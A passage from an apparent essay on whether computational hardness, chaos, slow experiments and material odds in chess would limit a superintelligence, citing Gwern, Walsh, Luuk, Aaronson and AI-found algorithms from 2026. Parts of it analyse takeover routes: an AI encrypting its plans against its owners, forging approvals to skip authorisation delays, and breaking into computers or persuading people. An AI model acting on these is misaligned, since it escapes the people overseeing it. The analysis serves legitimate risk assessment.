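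Naam's follow-up post used a better model, in which a designer at level 1 can produce an AI at level 2. If reaching level $x$ takes $x^2$ units of work, and a designer's output is proportional to its level, each generation follows from the last by

$$x_{k+1} = 2\sqrt{x_k}$$

The levels run 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approach a ceiling of 4, so Naam was right that growth in this model doesn't run away. If the work grows exponentially, as $e^x$, the ceiling is lower, at about 3.1. However, "intelligence" in the model means ability to do AI research, so an AI near the ceiling of 4 would still be almost four times as good at AI research as the entire team that started the process. The model also gives every generation the same amount of computation. Ten times as much would raise the ceiling from 4 to 40 if the work grows as $x^2$, and from 3.1 to 6.1 if it grows as $e^x$. Nobody has measured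 which curve is closer to how the work actually grows.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues more generally that even exponentially growing computing power can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster, and that no increase in computing power will make undecidable questions decidable. He expected AI to become superhuman within 30 or 40 years, but he denies that its intelligence would then grow exponentially, and complexity is one of six reasons he gives. He concedes that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, while AI researchers mostly use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. But he thinks the quality of heuristics has limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence won't be able to solve some classes of problem well.

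Yampolskiy replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that an AI doesn't have to answer undecidable questions to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He adds that other kinds of machine, such as quantum computers, would avoid most of the limits. This last argument is weaker, because no fast method for NP-hard problems is known, even for quantum computers.

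Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, makes a bolder argument from complexity in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), rejecting the fear of a superintelligence that nothing can stop. Adams argues that "intelligence" is too vague to prove anything about, whereas "hardness" has an exact meaning, and hardness results apply to every possible program, however clever. Hard problems would therefore limit an AI just as they limit people. Adams also suggests that people could build barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do when they make a cipher, but doesn't explain how.

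The point about vagueness is slightly overstated, because Legg and Hutter's formula is an exact definition, even if nobody can compute it. More importantly, a theorem that no program can solve a problem quickly doesn't establish how much better one program is than another. Whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity depends on how much better than humans it is at the problems that matter, and both sides could be far from the limit the theorem sets.

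### Five premises

To get from hard problems to a harmless AI takes several more steps, and Gwern writes them out:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly greater reward.
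5. A slightly greater reward makes little difference in the long run.

If all five premises are true, each AI makes little difference to the world and, with one more assumption, so do all of them together. Gwern accepts the logic but thinks every premise is doubtful or false.

The problem with the first two is that "NP-hard" describes the task of finding an exact answer for every possible input, including the hardest ones, and real tasks seldom require this. The best known method that is guaranteed to solve any travelling-salesman problem takes roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities. For 85,900 cities, the number of steps has almost 26,000 digits, yet researchers have found the shortest tour for a problem of that size, because its layout allowed them to rule out nearly all the alternatives. By 2007 they also had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest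 possible length, which is less than 5 extra kilometres in every 10,000.

3-SAT and related problems have a similar record. Engineers use programs that solve them every day to check software and plan deliveries. Gwern cites one planning program that handled a problem with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds. Go is also hard in the technical sense, possibly harder than any NP problem, yet machines now play it much better than people do.

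An agent can also change the task. A robot that is bad at finding its way around a warehouse does much better once someone puts markings on the floor. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on an online forum, makes the same point about complexity theory in general, noting that a particular case may have a regularity that the theorems ignore, or that there may be a way to avoid solving the problem at all. One commenter on the post notes that people design computer chips even though finding a design by random trial would take impossibly long.

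The third premise, that the best agent is only slightly ahead, is harder to dismiss. Gwern objects that complexity theory leaves out constant factors. If one program takes $n^2$ steps and another takes $1{,}000\,n^2$, the theory puts them in the same class, although the first is a thousand times faster. Careful programming and specialised chips can produce differences of several orders of magnitude. But the benefit of a speedup depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A thousandfold speedup allows an $n^2$ problem to be about 32 times larger, but a $2^n$ problem to have only about 10 more items. So the third premise is correct for a task that takes $2^n$ steps and has no shortcuts or acceptable approximations.

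Extra resources work in the same way. Naam kept the amount of computation fixed, which Gwern calls reasonable only for something like an AI that can never leave one computer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and at that rate the millionfold increase in the table above would take six years. With that increase, an AI could handle 1,000 times as many items in an $n^2$ problem, but only about 20 more items in a $2^n$ problem.

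The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, points out that humans face the same growth rates. If P differs from NP, that restricts every ordinary computer and probably human brains too, so we can't conclude from it that humans are safe from machines. Robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem to defeat humanity. "They'd merely need to be smarter than us", he writes, with better rules of thumb than evolution gave people. He adds that a proof that P equals NP might bring a robot uprising closer but wouldn't guarantee it.

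### Small advantages

Gwern answers the fourth premise by arguing that even a slight advantage at a task can bring an AI a large reward. The competitor who is just ahead often wins everything, as when a runner wins a race by a fraction of a second. Similarly, a shipping company whose profit is only a few per cent of its revenue gains a great deal by removing the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes.

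Small advantages also accumulate, contrary to the fifth premise. A chess program that wins 94% of its games against the best human would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern suggests that advantages can accumulate in the same way over a long sequence of actions if each step carries a small risk of a blunder. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and fails if any one of them does. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the plan with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it with probability of about 82%.

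The same arithmetic is less alarming when one failure ends the attempt. The chess program can lose a game and still win the match, but an AI whose owners would shut it down after one failure would have to be extremely reliable before a long plan was worth trying. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 200-step plan succeeds only about 13% of the time. Small advantages therefore accumulate best in activities such as trade and research, where a party can fail often and continue.

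Gwern's last piece of evidence comes from animals. A house mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, but hardly anyone would call it 284 times as intelligent. Humans have about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron apparently adds less intelligence than the one before, but these diminishing returns didn't stop humans from remaking the planet. The comparison doesn't show that individual brainpower was the cause, since, as Grace argues, much of the human advantage may come from accumulated culture.

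Together, these replies defeat the complexity argument as a general reason for calm. A huge advantage in computation or skill still gains very little on a problem if it has no useful structure, nobody can bypass it, and an approximate answer is worthless. But most of the tasks involved in gaining power, such as persuading people or running a company, aren't like this.

### How the limits moved in 2026

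The complexity argument also relies on limits that mathematicians have mostly assumed rather than proved. In 2026, AI systems proved some of these assumptions and refuted others.

Two of the refuted assumptions concerned problems that are already fairly easy. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$. Decades of work had produced only tiny savings, and many researchers assumed that the exponents 2 and 3 were the best possible. They used this assumption to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's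 model Claude discovered the algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

Ignoring constant factors, the change from $n^2$ to $n^{1.9992}$ saves about 1% of the work for a million numbers. It would halve the work only for lists of about $2^{1250}$ numbers, and the observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms. The refutation matters more as evidence about expert confidence. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches before, without success. Theorists had linked the other problems to these two to show that all of them were hard, and the same links now make many of them slightly faster to solve.

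The Exponential Time Hypothesis fell three weeks later. Since 1999 it had held that 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c$ greater than zero, so that the exponent must keep pace with the number of variables. Genewein and colleagues describe two results from October 2026 as candidate refutations. By November they were no longer just candidates. OpenAI announced its algorithm on 26 October with a computer-checked proof, and a day later came Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered and which also has a computer-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that the hypothesis was "toast" in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The number of steps is now at most

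$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

ignoring a factor that grows much more slowly. The $O$ hides a constant multiplier. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but only a little more slowly.

None of this helps anyone solve an actual 3-SAT problem. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (3-SAT's conditions), far more than any computer could store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves Anthropic's algorithm and works out when it would beat the best existing methods. In a favourable special case, with as many clauses as variables, it would need about $2^{420}$ clauses to beat them. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate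 is $2^{8.6\ \text{billion}}$ variables. The paper also proves that no algorithm built on the same plan can gain anything in general below about $2^{6000}$ variables, so better engineering would not make the approach practical.

The new algorithms don't speed up the travelling salesman problem even in theory. Fortnow explains that translating it into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables, and its best guaranteed methods still take about $2^n$ steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) examined other results that had depended on the refuted hypothesis and found that most still hold in a slightly weaker form if theorists return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an assumption from 1990. It implies that 3-SAT can't be solved in $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps, or with any other fixed power of $n$ below 1 in the exponent, and the new algorithms don't contradict it. A problem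 that needed about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps under the old hypothesis still needs more than $2^{n^{0.49}}$ under this one.

Other results made the limits firmer. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns equations of the form $x_i - x_j = b_{ij}$, with arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Suppose that some choice of values would satisfy 99% of the equations. The proof shows that finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard if the clock has enough hours. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a consequence, for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to get an approximation guaranteed to be even slightly better than those from one standard technique.

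An example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard technique always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing more is NP-hard. This supports Walsh's claim that heuristics have limits, but it applies only to the worst case. It doesn't rule out a clever program that reaches 99.9% on the networks people care about.

P versus NP remained open in late November 2026. Aaronson reports that OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly a tenth of them, and he takes some comfort that P versus NP is not on the list. An answer might not matter much in practice either way. If P equals NP but the quickest method takes $n^{100}$ steps, then ten cities would require $10^{100}$ steps.

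These results count both for and against the complexity argument. They weaken its premises, because experts had believed in some of these limits for decades and an AI found a way past them. Yampolskiy had expected better answers to such problems to come only from more hardware, but here they came from better ideas. But the gains are far too small to use. Aaronson knows of no direct practical implications of the results that OpenAI released on 6 October, though he expects some of the ideas behind them to have practical value once people understand them.

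### Encryption as protection for the weak

In encryption, people deliberately create a problem with no useful structure and make a stronger party solve it. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it easily. A common length for a key is 128 bits, which allows $2^{128}$ keys, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Someone who could test $10^{21}$ keys a second would need

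$$\frac{3.4 \times 10^{38}}{10^{21}} = 3.4 \times 10^{17}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11\ \text{billion years}$$

to try all of them, and half that on average. The rate is generous. If testing a key took just 40 operations, which is far fewer than a real cipher needs, it would take every AI chip that the world had in March 2026. An attacker with a million times more computation could finish in about 11,000 years. The owner of the message could cancel that improvement by adding 20 bits to the key, at almost no cost.

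In cryptography, exponential growth favours the weaker party. A person with an old phone can keep a secret from an opponent that owns every data centre on Earth. This is a rare case in which neither resources nor intelligence helps much, and Adams wants to generalise from it. Adams thinks most serious people are not worried about AI making cryptography obsolete.

The 11 billion years, however, assume that the attacker can do no better than try every key, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in everyday use. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough, because it would show only that some inputs are hard, and a cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find. The main exception is the one-time pad, whose key is random, as long as the message and never reused. It is provably secure against any amount of intelligence or computation, but the two parties must first safely exchange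 a large amount of secret key. For other ciphers, the evidence of security is that many clever people have looked for a shortcut and failed, and a superintelligence might find one.

In October 2026 Aaronson reported hearing from his sources that AI companies had discreetly begun to look for such shortcuts themselves, by investigating whether their latest internal models could break important cryptographic systems. AI had already strengthened one relevant limit. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One basic problem is to find the grid point closest to a given position. In August, as Aaronson noted at the time, an OpenAI model proved that even very rough answers to this problem are hard to find. This is encouraging, but encryption uses lattices with a special structure, and a result about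 the hardest lattices doesn't guarantee that the problem is hard for these.

Even a perfect cipher protects only the message. Gwern uses the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency to argue that mathematical difficulty is often among the least important factors in a system's security. Spies usually get in through faulty software, compromised equipment or the people who hold the keys. AI is already good at finding faulty software, and finding the flaws in the Linux kernel, for instance, didn't require breaking a cipher. Encryption also doesn't help someone whose opponent can take away the computer. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* expects some ciphers to defeat even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would limit it much in practice.

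Encryption protects whoever has the key from whoever doesn't, so it doesn't favour humans in particular. People can use it to keep an AI out of their files and to prove that an order really came from them. An AI could also use it to hide its plans, and its owners would then need 11 billion years to break the encryption, even with all the chips.

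## Limits set by prediction and experiment

A puzzle such as 3-SAT comes with all the information needed to solve it, so anyone who gets stuck lacks only computation or a good method. But nobody can work out next month's weather or the side effects of a new drug just by thinking harder about the facts they already have. Predicting the weather that far ahead would require measurements too fine for anyone to make, and finding the side effects requires an experiment that nobody has done.

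### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A forecaster who starts with an error of size $\delta$ has an error of about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after a time $t$, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $\Delta$, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting $\delta e^{\lambda T}$ equal to $\Delta$ and solving for $T$ gives the forecast horizon:

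$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. An error becomes about 2.72 times as large in each period of length $1/\lambda$, so $1/\lambda$, called the growth time, is a convenient unit of time.

Suppose someone measures an object's position to the nearest millimetre and needs to predict it to within a metre. The ratio $\Delta/\delta$ is 1,000, so the horizon is $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ growth times. An instrument a million times more precise, which measures to the nearest nanometre, would add only $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ growth times, extending the horizon to 20.7. Another millionfold improvement would add the same amount again.

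How long 14 growth times last depends on $\lambda$. For the orbits of the inner planets, one growth time is about 5 million years, so chaos doesn't interfere with planning a space mission. For weather, one growth time is only days. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and this 1966 finding led to the belief that useful forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks, as Vonich and Hakim recount in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025).

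If errors double every five days, the formula gives about 100 extra days of forecasting for a millionfold cut in starting errors and 17 for a tenfold cut. The gain in the real atmosphere is much smaller. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 calculation by Zhang and colleagues that a tenfold cut in today's starting errors would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days in total. *Predictability in the large* describes the formula as a rough estimate, and *Predictability*, a review of the subject, calls it too naive for any realistic system.

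The formula is too optimistic about weather because it uses a single growth rate, whereas errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about a gust soon becomes a mistake about a thundercloud, and later a mistake about a storm system. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, set out a classical argument for why this puts a fixed limit on forecasts. An error takes roughly as long to spread to the next larger size of eddy as an eddy takes to turn over, and an eddy half as large turns over in about 0.63 of the time. If each size is half the one above, the time before the error affects the largest eddies is at most

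$$T_0\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \dots) \approx 2.7\,T_0$$

where $T_0$ is the turnover time of the largest. Measuring ever smaller eddies adds ever smaller terms, so the horizon stays finite however small the starting error. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had proposed this kind of limit in 1969.

At scales below the smallest eddies, the logarithmic formula applies again, but it doesn't make longer predictions practical. Valadão and colleagues consider a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across. By their formula, extending the prediction horizon by one turnover time would require reducing the starting error by a factor with more than 13,000 digits. The random motion of molecules would overwhelm the measurement long before it became that precise.

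### What AI has done for weather forecasts

AI models forecast the weather better than the best physics-based models by many common measures, and they use far less computing power. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) note an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would require $10^{30}$ years of records. AI models do it with about 40 years of records. But their forecasts are still skillful for only a limited time, and the model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on observations lost its skill after 9.1 days.

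They attribute the accuracy to training data that leave out small, fast motions. A model learns how these affect the large ones on average without having to track them. But for the same reason, tiny errors grow much too slowly in the models, a fault that *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) also found in tests of four recent ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of the model Pangu-Weather that advance the weather by different time steps. Errors grew more realistically in the one-hour version than in the 24-hour version, but skill lasted only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

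Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, another AI model, for 732 dates and times in 2020 until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 cases run with more precise arithmetic, forecasts met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim could make these adjustments only because they already knew the weather of the following weeks. The same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%, so part of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. If tiny errors grow more slowly in AI models than in the atmosphere, the models may also be easier to predict. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is an exact limit, but Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find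 such starting conditions in time for a real forecast.

### Which human affairs are chaotic

Nobody has equations for politics or markets as good as those for moving air, so nobody can calculate a reliable $\lambda$ for them. The lack of good equations also limits prediction itself. *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, describes an experiment with a simple chaotic equation. Better measurements always extended the prediction horizon when the model was perfect, but eventually stopped helping when it was slightly wrong.

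Some human affairs, such as harvests, flights and naval battles, are chaotic because they depend on the weather. Others are sensitive to small events only when they are finely balanced. A margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidential election of 2000, so many small events could have changed the result, whereas a landslide is much harder to upset. Other things are steady. An insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones, and most of the people who will be 40 in 2046 are already 20. Weather has predictable averages too, and forecasters who average many slightly different forecasts can predict with some skill up to about 23 days ahead.

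Chaos therefore rules out some plans for gaining power, but not all of them. No amount of intelligence could make a plan reliable if it depended on what one official will say at a dinner eight months from now. A plan to sell useful software and buy computers with the proceeds doesn't need such a forecast. Chaos also limits the people trying to anticipate the AI. If errors in some political forecast grew 2.72-fold each month, a party whose starting errors were a million times smaller could forecast about 14 months further ahead than its rivals, a large advantage. But to make its starting errors that small, it would have to find out a great deal about what people were thinking and doing, which it couldn't do by reasoning alone.

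### Controlling what nobody can predict

The mathematician John von Neumann thought that unstable weather could be controlled. The physicist Freeman Dyson, recalling a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950, summed up its message from memory as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*). The idea is that if a small disturbance can change everything, so can a small deliberate push.

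For example, a child can balance a broom upright on a palm by watching it and moving the hand, even though nobody can predict which way the broom would fall. The child needs to forecast at most a fraction of a second ahead, because each correction removes the error before it grows large. To keep errors below $\Delta$, a controller has to measure and correct at least once in every period $T$. More precise measurements allow longer gaps between corrections, but the gap grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

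Controlling something in this way requires continual access to it. The child has a hand under the broom, but a party trying to steer an economy would need up-to-date information, some means of influencing the economy, and freedom from opposition. An AI with few resources may have none of these. Weather forecasts have improved enormously since von Neumann's talk, but people still cannot control the weather.

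People often avoid the problem by making plans that work whatever happens. A farmer who builds a reservoir doesn't need to know when it will rain. When the Allied commanders began planning the Normandy landings, they couldn't have forecast the weather of early June 1944, so they assembled their forces and waited for a forecast for the next day or so. A superintelligence could presumably find many more plans of this kind than people can, but it might have to test some of them first, which would take time.

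### A model of slow experiments

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that even a superintelligence could invent new technology no faster than experiments allow. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, gives the example of Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the mathematics and observations of the next two thousand years. An AI that starts with today's knowledge would likewise have to wait for experiments to produce new knowledge.

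In Luuk's model, intelligence affects which hypothesis an agent tests but not how long the test takes. The agent faces a pool of hypotheses, and a fraction $r$ of them are productive, meaning that a test would bring a real gain. Its intelligence is a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With probability $\beta$ it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability $r$. The chance that a given test succeeds is therefore

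$$p = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

On average an agent needs $1/p$ tests to get a success, so if each test takes time $\tau$, it waits $\tau/p$. Take a more intelligent agent with $\beta_1$ and a less intelligent one with $\beta_2$. Dividing the second agent's waiting time by the first's cancels $\tau$ and leaves the speed-up that intelligence brings:

$$M = \frac{\beta_1 + (1-\beta_1)\,r}{\beta_2 + (1-\beta_2)\,r}$$

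If $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.1$ and one hypothesis in ten is productive, then $M = 0.91/0.19 \approx 4.8$. If every hypothesis is productive, $M$ is 1, because choosing at random works just as well. As productive hypotheses become rarer, $M$ rises towards $\beta_1/\beta_2 = 9$ but never exceeds it.

Luuk then simulated agents at five levels of intelligence in six settings, 100 times each. The agents worked through 100 hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. Most settings added 300 or 900 worthless hypotheses. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. In two settings, ten hypotheses that many others depended on also required authorisation, which made a digital test take 20 times as long and a physical test 5 times as long. The table gives the average time that agents at three of the levels took to make every gain they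 could. The agents began with 70% of the knowledge in the first two settings and 10% in the others.

| Setting | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.9$ | $\beta = 1$ (perfect chooser) | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much already known, nothing worthless added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Much already known, 300 worthless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
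| Digital with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even the perfect chooser took 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. It wasted almost no tests, so most of the difference comes from each physical test taking 100 times as long.

Luuk uses the first two rows to argue against predictions of a sudden takeover. The 300 worthless hypotheses raised the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5 because the other agent wasted time on them, while the more intelligent agent's time hardly changed. According to Luuk, a sudden takeover would need both a large speed-up and a short total time, but in physical research the difficult searches that produce a large speed-up also require slow tests.

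The authorisation delays made the intelligent agent about 4.9 times slower in the digital setting and the ordinary one only 1.6 times slower. Luuk concludes that such delays are especially effective against superintelligent agents, and that governments and companies should focus more on limiting what AIs can do and find out than on limiting their intelligence. But the delays added 41 units to the intelligent agent's time and about 56 to the ordinary one's. The intelligent agent slowed by a larger factor because it took so little time without the delays. The simulated agents also cannot get around a delay, whereas a real AI might forge an approval or persuade someone to give one.

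If one unit is a day, the ordinary agent needs 24 years for the physical research and the intelligent one needs 2.7. Neither would be sudden, but a country that did 24 years of weapons research in under three would have an enormous advantage over its enemies.

### Whether intelligence can shorten the test

The ceiling on the speed-up follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. Setting $\beta_2 = 0.1$ assumes that the ordinary agent already makes the best possible choice at least a tenth of the time, so even a perfect chooser can't be more than ten times as fast. If $\beta_2$ were 0.001, the ceiling would be 1,000. In Luuk's simulation of the physical setting, the agent with $\beta = 0.9$ was 82 times faster than an almost random agent with $\beta = 0.0009$. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for human scientists, so we can't use the model to estimate how much faster a superintelligence would be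 than they are.

The model also assumes that both agents' tests take equally long, which Luuk calls its "strongest structural commitment". If the more intelligent agent's tests take $\tau_1$ and the other's take $\tau_2$, the speed-up becomes $M \times \tau_2/\tau_1$. An agent that was 4.8 times faster through better choices and also devised tests that took a tenth of the time would be 48 times faster, far above the supposed ceiling of 9. Luuk replies that scientists would have to validate a new method by slow experiments before relying on it. They would, but only once, and they could then use the method many times.

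A cleverer agent might also need fewer tests. Suppose one of 1,000 water samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. Testing a mixture of 500 samples shows which half contains the contaminated one, and repeating this with half of the remaining samples each time identifies it in ten tests. The saving grows with the number of samples, whereas Luuk argues that more informative experiments would save only a constant factor.

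Running tests in parallel would also help. In the simulation, agents test one hypothesis at a time, and the perfect chooser's 902 units amount to about nine physical tests in a row. If these tests were independent, an agent with enough laboratories could finish them all in 100 units. Luuk answers that many discoveries depend on earlier ones, and that running many experiments at once takes resources and permission. The second point is especially relevant to an AI that starts with neither.

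Simulation can sometimes replace physical tests. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which used to take laboratories months or years per protein. But it learned from shapes that laboratories had measured over decades, and researchers still check important predictions by experiment. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments have to run in real time when nobody can simulate the system precisely enough, as with the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. Several of these are also among the hardest things to forecast, largely because they can't be simulated precisely.

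### Where checking is fast and where it is slow

Most of the recent AI achievements that Genewein and colleagues list come from fields where results can be checked quickly. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests without waiting for anything outside the machine, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and keep whatever works. This is how an AI translated the Bun program so quickly. In mathematics, OpenAI's models produced hundreds of manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checked proofs. Fast checking also makes training easier, because developers can automatically reward a model for each correct answer. Anyone judging from these fields may therefore overestimate how quickly the same models would progress elsewhere.

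Medicine is also on the list, but for choosing hypotheses rather than finishing trials. Groups of AIs hold tournaments between rival ideas about which existing drugs might treat other diseases. After that choice, by Luuk's figures, making a new compound takes days to weeks, testing its toxicity takes weeks to months, clinical trials take years, and long-term effects can take decades to appear. Existing drugs are a clever choice partly because doctors already know a lot about their safety, which can shorten some of these steps.

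If finding a candidate drug takes four years and its trials take six, an AI that found candidates instantly would cut the total from ten years to six. That would be useful but far from an explosive speedup. Choosing better candidates could save much more time. If only one candidate in ten succeeds and a company can afford one set of trials at a time, the trials take 60 years on average to produce a success. If nine in ten succeed, they take less than seven years on average, which is nine times faster even though each trial is as long as before.

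Slow testing mainly hinders an AI whose plan for taking control depends on new physical inventions, such as the nanotechnology that often appears in stories of sudden takeover. The AI would have to obtain laboratories, materials and workers, and the years of testing would give others time to notice. Luuk accepts that this protection is much weaker where an attack is purely digital, or where a dangerous machine already exists and the AI only has to gain access to it. An AI with few resources would therefore have good reason to break into computers or win people over rather than invent anything.

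## What skill can do against superior material in chess

Chess lets us directly measure how much skill it takes to make up for a lack of resources. A strong player can give a much weaker one odds, which means starting the game without certain pieces. If the two then score equally, the missing pieces are worth as much as the difference in skill.

Elo ratings put a number on the skill. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score per game is

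$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal players each expect 0.5. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the ratio between their expected scores by ten. In the example from *Complexity no Bar to AI* of a program that wins 94% of its games, the program is Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, and the human is Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882. Komodo leads by 476 points, so its expected score is

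$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-476/400}} \approx 0.94$$

To win a five-game match without draws, it needs at least three wins, and the probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.94^{k}\, 0.06^{5-k} \approx 0.998$$

If no games were drawn, Carlsen would win about one game in 17 but only one match in 500. In practice, he would get much of his expected score of 0.06 per game from draws, which would make an upset even rarer. But this calculation assumes that both sides start with all their pieces.

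### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes an experiment from 2023 in which the two sides did not start equal. The author, an amateur with a rating of about 1100, played against Stockfish 14, a program rated about 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives the amateur an expected score of about one point in 1.3 million games. The table shows what happened when Stockfish started without some of its pieces. It counts material on the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

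| Stockfish plays without | Material, human against Stockfish | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | Lost only 1 game in 10 |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | Won about half |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | First win after about 50 games |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | Lost every game |

The method was to avoid serious blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, the human starts with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, or 1.3 times as much. Trading all the bishops and knights removes 12 points from each side and raises the ratio to 27 to 18, or 1.5. Trading the rooks as well makes it 17 to 8, more than double. Trades also simplify the game, leaving Stockfish fewer pieces with which to set traps and win back material.

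The extra rook helped much less than one would expect from its 5 points. A rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful late in the game, so the amateur was in effect playing the opening with equal material. By the time the rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. The same would apply to any resource that is slow to bring into action, such as an army still on the other side of an ocean.

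Extra material is also worth more to a better player. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight makes up for a rating gap of about 1,000 points if the weaker player is an International Master, the title just below grandmaster. The figure falls to about 600 points for a player rated 1800 and 300 for one rated 1100. For an average eight-year-old it is perhaps 50, because a child is likely to give away a piece or two anyway. If the same is true outside chess, humanity's factories and armies would protect it only to the extent that people used them competently.

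titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and uses much the same comparison with a grandmaster as AISafety.info. titotal objects that this reasoning would also predict a win for Stockfish without its queen, and Stockfish lost. On this view, there is always some gap in resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

### Playing against human mistakes

The experiment understated what skill can do, because Stockfish isn't built to beat humans from a losing position. It searches for the best move against perfect replies. A player who is a queen down loses to perfect replies whatever they do, so this method gives little reason to prefer a trap that most humans would fall into.

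*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with the game of rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be exploited, but wins only half of the decided games, even against someone who always plays rock. Playing paper every time would beat that opponent, but would lose if the opponent noticed and switched to scissors. Stockfish plays more like the random player. To win from far behind, a chess program has to risk moves that exploit its opponent's weaknesses but would fail against the right reply.

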